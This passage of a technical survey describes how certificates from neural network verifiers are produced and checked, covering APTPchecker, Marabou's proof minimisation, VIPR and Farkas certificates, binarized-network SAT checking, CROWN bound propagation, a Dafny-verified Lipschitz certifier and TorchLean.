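Three optimisations reduce that work. Before checking any leaf, the checker goes through the network layer by layer and tries to show that individual ReLUs are always active or always inactive in the input region. It replaces each such ReLU with a linear constraint. After ruling out a leaf, it tries the parent node, and if the parent has no solution either, it skips the sibling and moves up another level. It also checks separate leaves in parallel.

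The first two optimisations kept the number of leaves to check in each certificate below 1,000. Without them, 17 of the certificates had more than 2,000, and the largest had over 10,000. Fixing ReLUs in advance raised the number of problems solved by 36%, skipping siblings by 5%, and the two together by 46%.

### 363 of 400 problems

Duong and colleagues tested the checker on 16 image classifiers, with 25 local robustness properties for each. All 400 answers were UNSAT. A problem counted as solved if finding the answer, writing the certificate and checking it took no more than 1,000 seconds in total.

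| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units per network | 64–3,072 | 320–3,920 |
| Parameters per network | 27,000–1.7 million | 41,000–180,000 |
| Problems | 200 | 200 |
| Solved by NeuralSAT and APTPchecker | 186 | 177 |
| Solved by Marabou and its own checker | 69 | 1 |

The totals are 363 and 70. Much of the difference comes from the verifiers, since Marabou cannot produce a certificate for a problem it fails to solve in time. The comparison shows that verifiers can now produce certificates for networks about ten times the size of the ACAS Xu networks, but it gives little evidence about which checker is faster.

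The conference slides contain a fairer comparison. Duong and colleagues took 54 problems that Marabou had verified, extracted an APTP certificate for each, and timed both checkers. Marabou's checker took up to 785 seconds, with a mean of 204 and a median of 4. APTPchecker took at most 38 seconds, with a mean of 9 and a median of 3. The slides must have swapped the labels "mean" and "median", because they list a mean of 4 seconds for Marabou's checker, and the 785-second check alone puts the mean of 54 checks above 14 seconds.

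Surprisingly, solving the leaves again can be faster than multiplying vectors by a matrix. One likely reason is that Marabou's certificates contain very many bound lemmas, each with its own vector. Another is that APTPchecker ran on a machine with 64 cores and can skip leaves.

APTPchecker also handled certificates from different verifiers. Four configurations of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN proved between 337 and 400 of the properties, and APTPchecker certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of their certificates. NeuralSAT's certificates had fewer leaves than α,β-CROWN's (95 on average, against 230), but the leaves were harder to check. Duong and colleagues suggest that developers could use the fastest search while a system is still changing, then switch at the end to one that produces certificates that are easy to check.

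### "Proven correct"

The abstract of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* calls the checking algorithm "proven correct". The proof is a short prose argument that the leaves cover every activation pattern and the constraints describe the network exactly, so the property holds if no leaf has a solution. The argument is valid, but it assumes that Gurobi's answers are correct.

Duong and colleagues state this assumption and suggest running several solvers as a precaution. They argue that proof checkers normally rely on a few external tools, such as a theorem prover. The comparison is weak because Gurobi is a large commercial program whose code outsiders cannot inspect, and it computes in floating point. MIPVerify also uses Gurobi, with the same constraints for ReLUs. Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor from MIPVerify by exploiting rounding, and nothing in APTPchecker's design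 rules out the same attack. Many other verifiers use Gurobi too, so a single fault in Gurobi could cause a verifier to give a wrong answer and APTPchecker to accept it.

The program has about 800 lines of Python. Duong and colleagues examined part of it with CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a program using symbols instead of particular inputs. They wrote a simplified version of about 100 lines that left out the optimisations and replaced Gurobi with an invented test of whether the numbers representing a leaf add up to at least 0. CrossHair checked whether this version returns "certified" exactly when every leaf passes the test. It confirmed this on 58 paths before reaching its time limit, and the overall status was "unknown".

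This gives some confidence in the loop over the leaves, which is the simplest part of the program. The exercise did not cover the constraints, the bounds, the reading of the ONNX file or the optimisations. APTPchecker has therefore been tested but not verified, unlike the checker in Imandra, which is verified.

### From Gurobi's answer to exact fractions

Users would not have to trust Gurobi if each leaf came with evidence that a simple program could check. For a leaf that is a linear program, the evidence is a Farkas vector, which solvers such as Gurobi can output in floating point.

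Many other leaves can also become linear programs if a may take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then allow every input-output pair of the ReLU, along with some others, so if they have no solution, neither does the leaf. In the |x| network, l = −1 and u = 1, so the two upper limits on f are f ≤ a and f ≤ z + 1 − a. Adding them gives 2f ≤ z + 1, or f ≤ (z + 1)/2, the inequality that settles the |x| query without a split.

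Gokavarapu writes all the constraints as inequalities A·v ≤ b and gives an exact test for a vector w of fractions. No entry of w may be negative, wᵀ·A must be zero, and wᵀ·b must be negative. The weighted inequalities then add up to a contradiction, "0 is at most a negative number". At most d + 1 entries of w need to be non-zero, where d is the number of variables. The paper is theoretical, and its examples are small enough to check by hand.

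A rounded vector nearly always fails the second condition. Suppose the solver returns 0.999 instead of 1 as the multiplier for f₂ ≤ 1 in the inactive branch of the |x| query. With each bound written as an expression that cannot be negative, the sum is

(f₁ + f₂ − y) + (0 − f₁) + 0.999·(1 − f₂) + (y − 1.5) = 0.001·f₂ − 0.501.

A term with f₂ is left over. *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers* (Szeider, 2026) removes such remainders with the variables' own bounds. Adding 0.001·(1 − f₂) here cancels the term and leaves −0.5, which is an exact contradiction. The repair always cancels the remainder if the variable has a finite bound on the side needed. But it moves the total towards zero, so a vector with a large enough error or a leaf with a small enough margin can still fail.

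Szeider first replaces each floating-point multiplier with a nearby fraction whose denominator is at most a million. If the repaired sum is not a valid proof, he raises the limit tenfold and tries again, up to 10¹⁸. All the tests use exact arithmetic, so a bad answer from Gurobi can make the procedure fail but cannot lead to a false proof.

The Imandra checker would not need the repair as a separate step, since it computes the multipliers for the bounds itself. A tree of ReLU splits with an exact Farkas vector at each leaf is almost the kind of certificate it accepts. The obstacle is the inequality f ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), of which f ≤ (z + 1)/2 is an instance. Marabou's equations and bounds do not imply it, and the theorem has no rule that lets a certificate add it. A leaf that depends on it would need further splits or a newly proved rule.

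### Certificates for integer programs

If the looser constraints do have a solution, a single Farkas vector cannot close the leaf, and the certificate has to include the search that Gurobi performs inside it. Researchers in optimisation have a format for this, called VIPR, which *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced. A certificate lists the original constraints and then a series of new ones, each derived from earlier lines by one of four rules, as Szeider describes them:

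- Add up constraints with fractional multipliers.
- Round a bound to a whole number, if the expression it limits can only take whole values.
- Assume a constraint, such as a ≤ 0.
- Combine two derivations, one that assumes a ≤ 0 and one that assumes a ≥ 1. Since a is a whole number, one of the two must hold, and the result no longer depends on either assumption.

The last two rules express a split on a ReLU, so one VIPR certificate could contain both the splits the verifier recorded and those a solver needs inside the leaves. The |x| query needs only the first rule. Multiplying each of the four upper limits on f₁ and f₂ by ½ and adding them gives f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5.

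The original checker, viprchk, works with exact fractions but has no correctness proof. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* page now lists a verified checker, cake_vipr, written in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. In principle, a verifier could output a tree, an exact solver could complete the leaves, and cake_vipr could check the result. These parts exist, but no published system is known to combine them for neural networks.

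Even with such a system, users would still have to trust or prove that the network was translated correctly into an integer program and that the bounds l and u are correct. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) points out that VIPR checks a proof only against the integer program written in the certificate file. Each bound is a linear inequality, so it could have its own proof. Gokavarapu defines a suitable certificate for this, a set of non-negative multipliers that combine known inequalities into the new one.

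The other is the meaning of the format. VIPR files do not list the assumptions behind each derived constraint, so the checker has to work them out. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) treats this as a possible ambiguity and makes the assumptions explicit before defining a valid certificate. If two programs disagreed about which assumptions were still open, one might accept a result that holds in only half of the cases.

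### What stands in the way at scale

Checking Farkas vectors is probably not the main difficulty. For the largest network in the APTP experiments, checking one vector takes about 1.7 million multiplications. Checking one for each of 230 leaves, the average for α,β-CROWN, takes about 400 million, which a compiled program could do with exact fractions in minutes or hours.

Producing the evidence is much harder. A leaf with 400 undecided ReLUs may need a long search, and a complete certificate must justify every branch of that search. Gurobi does not write such certificates. SCIP does in its exact mode, but according to its documentation, the certificates are incomplete if the solver adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that shorten the search. SCIP adds them by default. In the original VIPR experiments, SCIP also could not use its usual choice of bounding methods when it wrote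 certificates, which made it slower.

*Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) shows how to certify an important family of cutting planes, so this restriction may loosen. The paper also describes a formal correctness proof for the whole solver as unrealistic because of the solver's size and complexity. Desmartin and colleagues chose to certify Marabou's answers for the same reasons.

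Szeider's program, Vorc, does not need an exact solver. It first runs Gurobi on the whole problem to get a supposedly optimal solution, then does its own branch and bound to prove that no better one exists, using Gurobi to solve the linear program at each node. On 69 generated problems, its certificates were on average 14.4 times smaller than SCIP's. On 223 standard test problems from industry and research, with an hour for each, Vorc solved 14 that SCIP could not but failed on 26 that SCIP solved. None of these experiments involved neural networks, whose constraints have far more non-zero coefficients than those of most integer programs. Szeider found that Vorc's size advantage shrinks as constraints become denser.

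The most direct remedy would be to reduce the solver's work. α,β-CROWN closed each of its leaves in a fraction of a second by propagating linear bounds, so a short argument for each leaf already exists. APTP discards that argument, and Gurobi has to find another. Certifying the linear bounds themselves would preserve the original argument.

### Removing lemmas that the proof does not need

Marabou's certificates, by contrast, record too much. Marabou stores every bound lemma as soon as it deduces it, before anyone can tell whether the final contradiction will depend on that lemma. In November 2025, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* presented a way to delete unnecessary lemmas during the search.

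When Marabou closes a leaf, the method multiplies the leaf's Farkas vector by the matrix. The resulting sum depends on a variable's upper bound if the variable's coefficient is positive, and on its lower bound if the coefficient is negative. If a lemma supplied that bound, the lemma is needed. The method then checks the lemma's own vector in the same way, considering only lemmas that Marabou derived earlier, and continues until it reaches bounds that came from the query or from splits. Once Marabou has finished with a node and everything below it, it deletes the lemmas at that node that no vector has used.

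The two valid proofs for the active branch of the |x| query differ in whether they use the lemma f₂ ≤ 0. The longer vector gives aux₁ + aux₂ − y, which does not contain f₂, so the lemma is unnecessary. The shorter vector gives f₁ + f₂ − y, which uses the lemma and has a largest value of −0.5.

A second step removes lemmas that a vector uses but could do without. Without the lemma that lowers the upper bound of f₂, that bound would return to 1 and the largest value would rise by 1, to 0.5. The lemma must stay because the largest value has to be negative. For the query y ≥ 2.5, the largest value would be −1.5 with the lemma and −0.5 without it, so the lemma could go. For each vector, the method sorts the lemmas by how much they contribute and drops the smallest first, as long as the largest value stays negative, which removes as many as possible from that vector. A variant first drops the lemmas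 that depend on the most others, in the hope that those others will become unnecessary too.

The published algorithm makes a small mistake here by dropping a lemma even when the contributions exactly use up the margin. The largest value is then 0, which proves a bound but not a contradiction, so a sound checker would reject the leaf. Such mistakes don't make the checker unsound, because it doesn't rely on the algorithm being correct.

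Isac, Refaeli and colleagues tested three versions on six sets of queries. The table compares Marabou's original certificates with those of the variant they consider the best of the three. Size is the total number of vectors for leaves and lemmas, and all values are averages.

| Queries | Size before | Size after | Solving, before and after | Checking, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 266 s, 288 s | 66 s, 8 s |
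| Control systems (cersyve) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 87 s, 105 s | 14 s, 3 s |
| Handwritten digits (CORA) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,278 s, 1,406 s | 1,633 s, 365 s |
| Wine types (MaxLeaky) | 55,343 | 34,847 | 61 s, 60 s | 2.7 s, 1.9 s |
| Robotics | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.55 s, 0.59 s | 0.32 s, 0.11 s |
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 15 s, 16 s | 5.9 s, 1.0 s |

The certificates shrank by 37% to 82%, and checking became about 30% to 88% faster. Solving took 7% to 20% longer, except on the wine queries, where it became slightly faster. On the digit classifier, checking had taken longer than solving, but with the smaller certificates it took less time.

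Memory matters at least as much as time. Of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, 57 had failed because Marabou used up its 16 GB of memory while recording the certificate. With only the first step, which finds unused lemmas, none ran out of memory, and the number of UNSAT answers with a certificate rose from 82 to 107. The variant that looks best in the table produced certificates for only 96, because it does more work on each lemma and still ran out of memory 20 times. On safeNLP, with a limit of 2 GB, about a fifth of the 1,080 queries still ran out of memory with every version.

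The experiments used Marabou's C++ checker. Most of the smaller certificates presumably still contain lemmas, so the Imandra theorem does not cover them, and Isac, Refaeli and colleagues name a verified checker that supports lemmas as future work. Minimization can occasionally bring a certificate under the theorem by removing all its lemmas. In the paper's example where two lemmas replace every split, the second step removes both lemmas because the Farkas vector does not need them, leaving only that vector.

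### Proofs about a smaller network

Another way to shorten a certificate is to prove the property for a smaller network. Verifiers often do this to save time, but until 2025 none could justify the simplification in a certificate. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, from June 2025, divides the certificate into a proof that the query about the smaller network is UNSAT and a proof that, if so, the query about the original network is also UNSAT.

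The paper takes its simplification method from the verifier CORA, which removes units whose outputs stay in similar ranges and adds an interval to the next layer to account for them. In the |x| network, f₂ lies between 0 and 1. Removing it gives y = f₁ + p, where p can be any number from 0 to 1. For every x, some p gives the same output as the original network. The smaller network has one ReLU, and y is at most 2. This proves y < 2.5 without a split, but not y < 1.5, because x = 1 and p = 1 give y = 2. That is not a counterexample for the original network, where f₂ is 0 at x = 1. The verifier then has to restore some of the removed units and try again.

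The proposed algorithm first uses any verifier to search for a smaller network that works, without recording anything, and produces the two proofs only after it finds one. Marabou can write the first proof in its existing format if p becomes an additional input with its own bounds. For the second proof, the checker receives both networks and confirms, layer by layer, that the remaining weights are unchanged and that the new interval equals the removed units' ranges multiplied by their weights. This calculation is short and could be done in exact arithmetic, but it depends on the ranges of the removed units, so those need a proof too.

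Such a translation is easy to get wrong. In the paper's example, three removed units contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, but the encoding for Marabou allows −0.05 to 0.45, the range the paper gives for the output itself. A checker for the second part should catch this kind of error.

The work is still an unimplemented design, so nobody has measured how much smaller the certificates become or how often the smaller network is precise enough.

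### Networks without fractions

Researchers already have fast solving, certificates and a checker verified down to machine code for binarized networks. In these networks, every weight is 1 or −1, and each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum plus a constant is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) extended a SAT solver and a verified proof checker to handle such units directly.

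Take a unit x₄ that outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 ≥ 0. Since −x₂ equals (1 − x₂) − 1, the condition is the same as

x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 2.

x₄ is 1 exactly when at least two of these three statements are true: x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0, and x₃ is 1. Every unit can be rewritten as a count like this.

Counting removes the arithmetic problem because the sums are small whole numbers, which computers add exactly in any order. A constant that is not a whole number can be rounded up, since "at least 1.3" and "at least 2" mean the same for a count. The solver and the checker need no fractions, tolerances or Farkas vectors. The running network can also compute exactly what the mathematical one does, so attacks that rely on rounding errors don't work.

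The certificates consist of clauses, as in ordinary SAT solving, but they add one new kind of step, which derives a clause from a unit. For example, if x₄ is 0, at most one of the three statements is true, so x₁ and x₃ cannot both be 1. The checker, cake_xlrup-BNN, confirms such a step by counting. An unverified program first fills in details of the certificate, but as with VeriPB and CakePB, its errors cannot cause a false acceptance.

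Yang and colleagues tested this on 960 robustness queries, of which 125 were UNSAT. The table shows how many of the 125 each combination solved and certified with a 500-second time limit.

| Solver and checker | Solved | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN and cake_xlrup-BNN | 125 | 124 |
| CaDiCaL and cake_lpr | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat and VeriPB | 123 | 67 |

The other two combinations translate the units into ordinary clauses or into linear inequalities over 0 and 1. RoundingSat solved nearly everything, but VeriPB could check only about half of its proofs in time. A proof format that matches the structure of the network can therefore matter as much as a fast solver. Each new rule also needs a soundness proof, and Yang and colleagues supplied one for theirs. They still had to switch off two of the solver's techniques because the format could not express them.

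The certificates exposed a bug during development. When a unit's output was 0, the solver reversed the statements it was counting but did not update its record of which ones to watch, and it then derived wrong conclusions. Yang and colleagues report that this bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

They also certified estimates of how many inputs in a region the network mislabels, which is more informative when at least one such input almost always exists. Each estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. Their tools certified 827 of the 960 estimates, compared with 41 for the earlier clause-based method.

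These results do not transfer to ReLU networks, whose weights can be any fraction, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to train a binarized network. The checker's theorem also covers only the formula, so the program that translates the network into that formula must still be trusted. This translation is simpler than for a ReLU network because each unit becomes one line.

Yang and colleagues write that "no fully verified proof checker currently exists for traditional neural network verification frameworks". Their paper appeared in the summer of 2025, shortly before the Imandra theorem, and the claim no longer holds for Marabou's certificates without bound lemmas. It still holds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with APTP certificates, because their checker depends on Gurobi.

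## 2025–2026: checking bound propagation, the method of the incomplete verifiers

A checker that repeated α,β-CROWN's calculation of linear bounds would not need Gurobi. The basic method, CROWN, involves no search. An incomplete verifier runs it once over the whole input region, while α,β-CROWN runs it again in each branch.

### How CROWN bounds a network

CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

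α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin, and the verifier is free to choose its slope α. A ReLU that is always active or always inactive in the region needs no such lines.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier works backwards from the output, a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. For an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if negative. It then writes each ReLU's input z as a weighted sum of the layer before, and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain. The bound is the largest value of the resulting linear function on the input box. The pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

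In the |x| network, the inputs of both ReLUs lie between −1 and 1, so f ≤ (z + 1)/2 for each. Adding the two inequalities gives

y = f₁ + f₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

This proves y < 1.5 without a split, whereas interval arithmetic gave only y ≤ 2. This works because both bounds are functions of x, so x cancels.

### What α and β do

The slopes α affect how tight the lower bounds are. In the |x| network, y ≥ α₁·x − α₂·x, and suppose the property to prove is y > −0.5. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the bound is y ≥ x, which can be as low as −1, so the proof fails. With equal slopes, x cancels again and y ≥ 0, which proves the property. The best slopes depend on the property and on all the later layers, so α,β-CROWN searches for them with gradient methods, as in training a network.

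The multipliers β bring in the information from a split. In the active branch of the |x| network, z₁ ≥ 0 and therefore x ≥ 0. The backward pass does not know this, because it maximises over the original box. For f₂ it finds f₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, which is 1 at x = −1, an input outside the branch. Since x is never negative in the branch, adding β·x for some β ≥ 0 can only raise the right-hand side there:

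f₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2 + β·x.

With β = ½, x cancels and the bound falls from 1 to ½. (The true value is 0. The verifier finds it if it also lowers the upper bound of z₂ to 0, which makes the second ReLU inactive.)

Any α between 0 and 1 and any β ≥ 0 give a true bound, so a bug in the search for them can make the bound too loose to be useful, but not false. The verifier could therefore record its splits and the values of α and β for each leaf as a certificate, and the checker would redo the backward pass with those values. The pass only adds up inequalities with non-negative multipliers, so the verifier could also write this proof as a Farkas vector.

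### What makes the check hard

The upper line is a valid bound only if l and u are valid bounds on z. When z is at least 0, the line exceeds z by −l·(u − z)/(u − l), which is never negative because z ≤ u. When z is below 0, the line is never negative because z ≥ l. If a certificate for the |x| network gave 0.2 instead of 1 as the upper bound of both z₁ and z₂, the upper lines would become (z + 1)/6, and the backward pass would give y ≤ 1/3. A checker that did not verify the recorded bounds would then accept a proof of y < 0.5, although y is 1 at x = 1.

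So l and u need proofs too, and those proofs depend on bounds from earlier layers. According to Li and colleagues, the simplest and tightest way to get these bounds is to run the backward pass for every unit as if it were the output. In a network with 1.7 million weights, the final bound takes about 1.7 million multiplications. With 3,000 hidden units and two passes for each, the earlier bounds could take up to 10 billion. A checker does this work only once if all the leaves share the same bounds, but if the verifier tightens them after each split, the checker has to check the new bounds too.

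The verifier also computes these bounds in rounded arithmetic, usually on a GPU. An exact checker doesn't have to reproduce the verifier's numbers, since a final bound of 1.0000001 instead of 1 still proves y < 1.5. Reusing rounded values of l and u is risky, however, because the upper line is false if either is even slightly too tight. Rounding everything outward is safe but can make the bounds too loose to be useful. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested GPUPoly, which computes linear bounds on a GPU and allows for rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, it certified almost no inputs on four of five image classifiers, because its allowance for rounding used up the margins.

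Exact fractions avoid rounding but can grow very long. The weights in a network file are fractions whose denominators are powers of two, and their sums and products are too. But the slope u/(u − l) brings in a new denominator for each ReLU, and the backward pass multiplies slopes from one layer to the next. A checker could shorten the numbers by using a slightly higher line. For l = −1 and u = 2, the exact line is (2/3)·(z + 1). The line 0.667·z + 0.667 is 0 at z = −1 and 2.001 at z = 2, so it is not below the ReLU at either end. Because a ReLU bends upwards, the line can't be below it in between either, so the checker only needs to test the two ends exactly.

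The number of subproblems is another difficulty, because α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of them at once on a GPU. A checker that needed one second for each of 20,000 leaves would run for about five and a half hours on a single processor core. α,β-CROWN can also tighten its bounds with cutting planes that link several ReLUs. Redoing the backward pass assumes that these cutting planes are valid, so each one needs a separate proof.

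### A certifier proved in Dafny

A certificate is unnecessary if the program that gives the answer is simple enough to prove correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) proved such a program correct. It uses a method much simpler than CROWN and is written in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what each function must guarantee and a tool checks that the code meets those guarantees.

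The method uses Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a function can change. For each pair of labels, the program computes a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the lead of one label over the other by at most L·d. An answer is robust up to a distance ε if the winning label leads each other label by more than L·ε for that pair. Distance is Euclidean, not the largest change in any one coordinate. The program computes each L once per network, and checking an answer then takes about 8 milliseconds.

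To get L, the program multiplies together the largest factors by which the layers' matrices can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so it doesn't raise L. The resulting bound can be loose. In the |x| network, the first layer turns x into (x, −x), which is √2 times as long, and the second layer adds the two numbers, which can also stretch a vector by √2. So L is 2, although |x| never changes faster than x. Starting from y = 0 at x = 0, the method proves only y ≤ 2 on [−1, 1], which is no better than interval arithmetic. It works well only for networks whose training has kept the layers' stretch factors small.

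The usual way to compute a stretch factor, power iteration, approaches it from below, so the result is too small if the program stops early, and a check that relies on it would be unsound. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the factor from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the stretch factor. Each step then replaces the matrix M with MᵀM and takes one more square root of the norm than the step before. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose stretch factor is 1, the estimates are 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and so on. To keep the fractions short, the program rescales the matrix after each step, cuts every entry to 16 decimal places and adds a proven limit on the error this causes.

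The theorem covers the Dafny code itself, which a compiler turns into a program that computes with exact fractions. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, including two about Gram iteration. The theorem applies only to fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which excludes most ordinary networks.

Before writing their own program, Tobler and colleagues examined an earlier certifier of the same kind by Leino and colleagues. It was a short program whose mathematics looks simple, but they found two serious coding errors in it. To show the first, they took a network for handwritten digits with no special robustness and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but the error made the certifier compute far too small a value for L. It reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test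 images were correctly classified and robust up to a distance of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified. The second error made the certifier accept any answer in which all labels had the same score, however large ε was.

The Dafny proof rules out such errors with almost no loss of precision. On a network for handwritten digits with eight hidden layers, the program certified 95.74% of the test images for ε = 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified certifier. For pictures of clothing, it certified 83.65% for ε = 0.25, after 20 minutes computing L. For small colour photographs, computing L took hours, and only 35.95% of the photographs were both certified and correctly classified for ε = 0.141. The best unverified result for this distance is 78.1%, on a more advanced type of network.

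Murray later replaced the exact fractions with 64-bit floating point and a running limit on the rounding error, which made computing the stretch factors orders of magnitude faster. He proved the mathematics in Rocq, but the certifier that runs is a separate Python program without a correctness proof. The earlier Dafny version was unusual because its proof covered the program itself.

Murray developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and checked the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements himself. This is direct evidence that AI systems can help with the work of proving theorems about neural network certifiers, and in a theorem prover other than Lean.

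Other researchers prove individual bound propagation rules rather than whole programs. ProveSound, a tool from 2025, uses a general constraint solver to prove that rules written in a small language called ConstraintFlow are sound for networks of any architecture. It would reject a version of CROWN that allowed α = 2, since the lower line would then be above the ReLU at z = 1. But the proof covers only the rule as written in ConstraintFlow, so a mistake like the pooling bug could still occur in α,β-CROWN's hand-optimised GPU code.

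### TorchLean: a theorem about CROWN certificates

*TorchLean* comes closer to a verified checker for linear bounds. It represents a network in Lean as a graph with one node per operation, and gives each operation a precise meaning. According to TorchLean's *Verification*, the certificate lists an interval and two linear bounds for each node, along with the slopes α. The checker goes through the nodes in order, recomputes each node's linear bounds from those of the preceding nodes, and rejects the certificate if the results differ from the recorded bounds by more than a tolerance.

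The certificate also has entries called β, which are 1 for an active ReLU, −1 for an inactive one and 0 for one that could be either. They are different from the β multipliers of α,β-CROWN. The checker accepts a 1 only if the recorded interval for z contains no negative numbers. For the first ReLU in the |x| network, it would reject a 1 with x in [−1, 1], but accept a 1 if the verifier had split the input region and the certificate covered only [0, 1]. Splitting on a ReLU deep inside a network is different, because the inputs that make it active rarely form a box. α,β-CROWN handles such a split with its multipliers, but TorchLean's format has no field for them.

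The main theorem appears in TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)*. If each node comes after the nodes it depends on, the bounds at every node agree with the rule for computing them, and this rule is sound, then the network's true value at every node lies within the bounds. The proof goes through the graph node by node, as the Imandra proof goes through the tree of splits. Because the rule's soundness is an assumption, the theorem can be used for several versions of CROWN. Separate theorems in TorchLean prove soundness for the rules with α and with the active and inactive entries.

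All of this concerns real numbers. Applying the result to a floating-point run of the checker would require another theorem, which TorchLean's documentation describes as future work.

### Six of thirty properties

The developers tested *TorchLean* on 30 robustness properties of fully connected networks for handwritten digits, in the format of VNN-COMP:

| Where the bounds come from | Method | Properties proved | Time |
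|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | CROWN with α | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| External program on a CPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| External program on a GPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The external program proved more than twice as many properties, probably because it searches for good slopes, while the Lean code only applies the slopes it is given. A certificate would contain exactly those slopes, so Lean could in principle confirm the other seven properties by repeating the calculation. The developers say that the external results count only after such a replay, and they report no replay for these seven.

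For the results they label "Lean-verified", Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks every proof, has not checked a proof that any of the six properties holds. The kernel can compute with whole numbers and fractions, but it has no definition of the arithmetic on Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which the test used for speed. For each property, a compiled Lean program computed a bound in rounded arithmetic and found it good enough, so the theorem about real numbers doesn't apply to the run.

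For ordinary networks with margins well away from zero, the six answers are very likely right. The weakness matters most in the cases that Jia and Rinard looked for, where the margin is so close to zero that rounding can change its sign. The tolerance in the certificate check raises a similar concern. Suppose the recorded bound for the |x| network were y ≤ 0.9999999 and the computed one y ≤ 1. The recorded bound would pass a check with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. If the program then used that bound, it would accept a proof of y < 1, which is false at x = 1. A checker can avoid this by using its own computed bound in every later step.

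*TorchLean* also includes a bit-level model of 32-bit floating point written in Lean, so Lean's kernel can check proofs about it. Intervals whose endpoints are computed with this model provably contain the exact results, but the model is slow. In one experiment with a neural controller, a short search for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python code and about 1,212 seconds with the model. The arithmetic may not account for all of the difference, but the slowdown suggests why the developers did not use the model for the 30 properties.

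The way Lean runs a checker also affects what the user has to trust. By default, LeanCert, a Lean library that proves numerical facts such as log 2 < 0.7, runs its checker as compiled code, so the user has to trust the compiler and the runtime system as well as the kernel. The kernel can also evaluate the checker, and then the user trusts only the kernel. Both modes produce a theorem, because Lean can reason about the kind of arithmetic the checker uses.

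The current version of TorchLean includes FloatLib, a library for proving bounds on rounding errors, and its developers describe TorchLean's guarantees more cautiously. TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* explains that running the check shows only that the checker accepted the certificate. A guarantee about the network also needs the checker's soundness theorem with all its assumptions, and a Lean proof needs kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted the certificate.

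In a second experiment, *TorchLean* certified 318 of 360 digit images, and the classifier labelled 349 of the 360 correctly. This is little evidence about ReLU networks, because the classifier is a single linear layer with no ReLUs. The smallest lead of one label over another is then the minimum of a linear function on a box, which a program can compute directly, without relaxing or splitting ReLUs or justifying bounds from earlier layers.

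### Leaves without their bounds

TorchLean can also read the leaves of an α,β-CROWN branch-and-bound search. TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* describes the format, in which each leaf contains a box of inputs, the lower bounds α,β-CROWN computed for it, and the thresholds those bounds had to exceed. Lean checks that each box lies inside the original region and that at least one bound in each verified leaf exceeds its threshold. It does not recompute the bounds, so the user still has to trust α,β-CROWN for them, as the developers state.

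The published list of checks also lacks a test that the leaves cover the whole region. The exporting program computes the region from the leaves, by taking the smallest and largest value of each input. For example, the property y > 0.4 is false for the |x| network, because y is 0 at x = 0. A file with only the leaves [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1] would still pass every check on the list, although neither leaf contains that point. In both leaves, y is at least 0.5, so the bounds are correct and above the threshold, and both leaves lie inside the computed region, [−1, 1]. The Imandra checker's data type for proof trees rules out this mistake.

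### Certificates in exact fractions

The other way to avoid rounding is to write the bounds as exact fractions from the start. In Gokavarapu's theory from December 2025, a vector w with no negative entries proves a new inequality cᵀ·v ≤ t from the known inequalities A·v ≤ b if wᵀ·A = cᵀ and wᵀ·b ≤ t.

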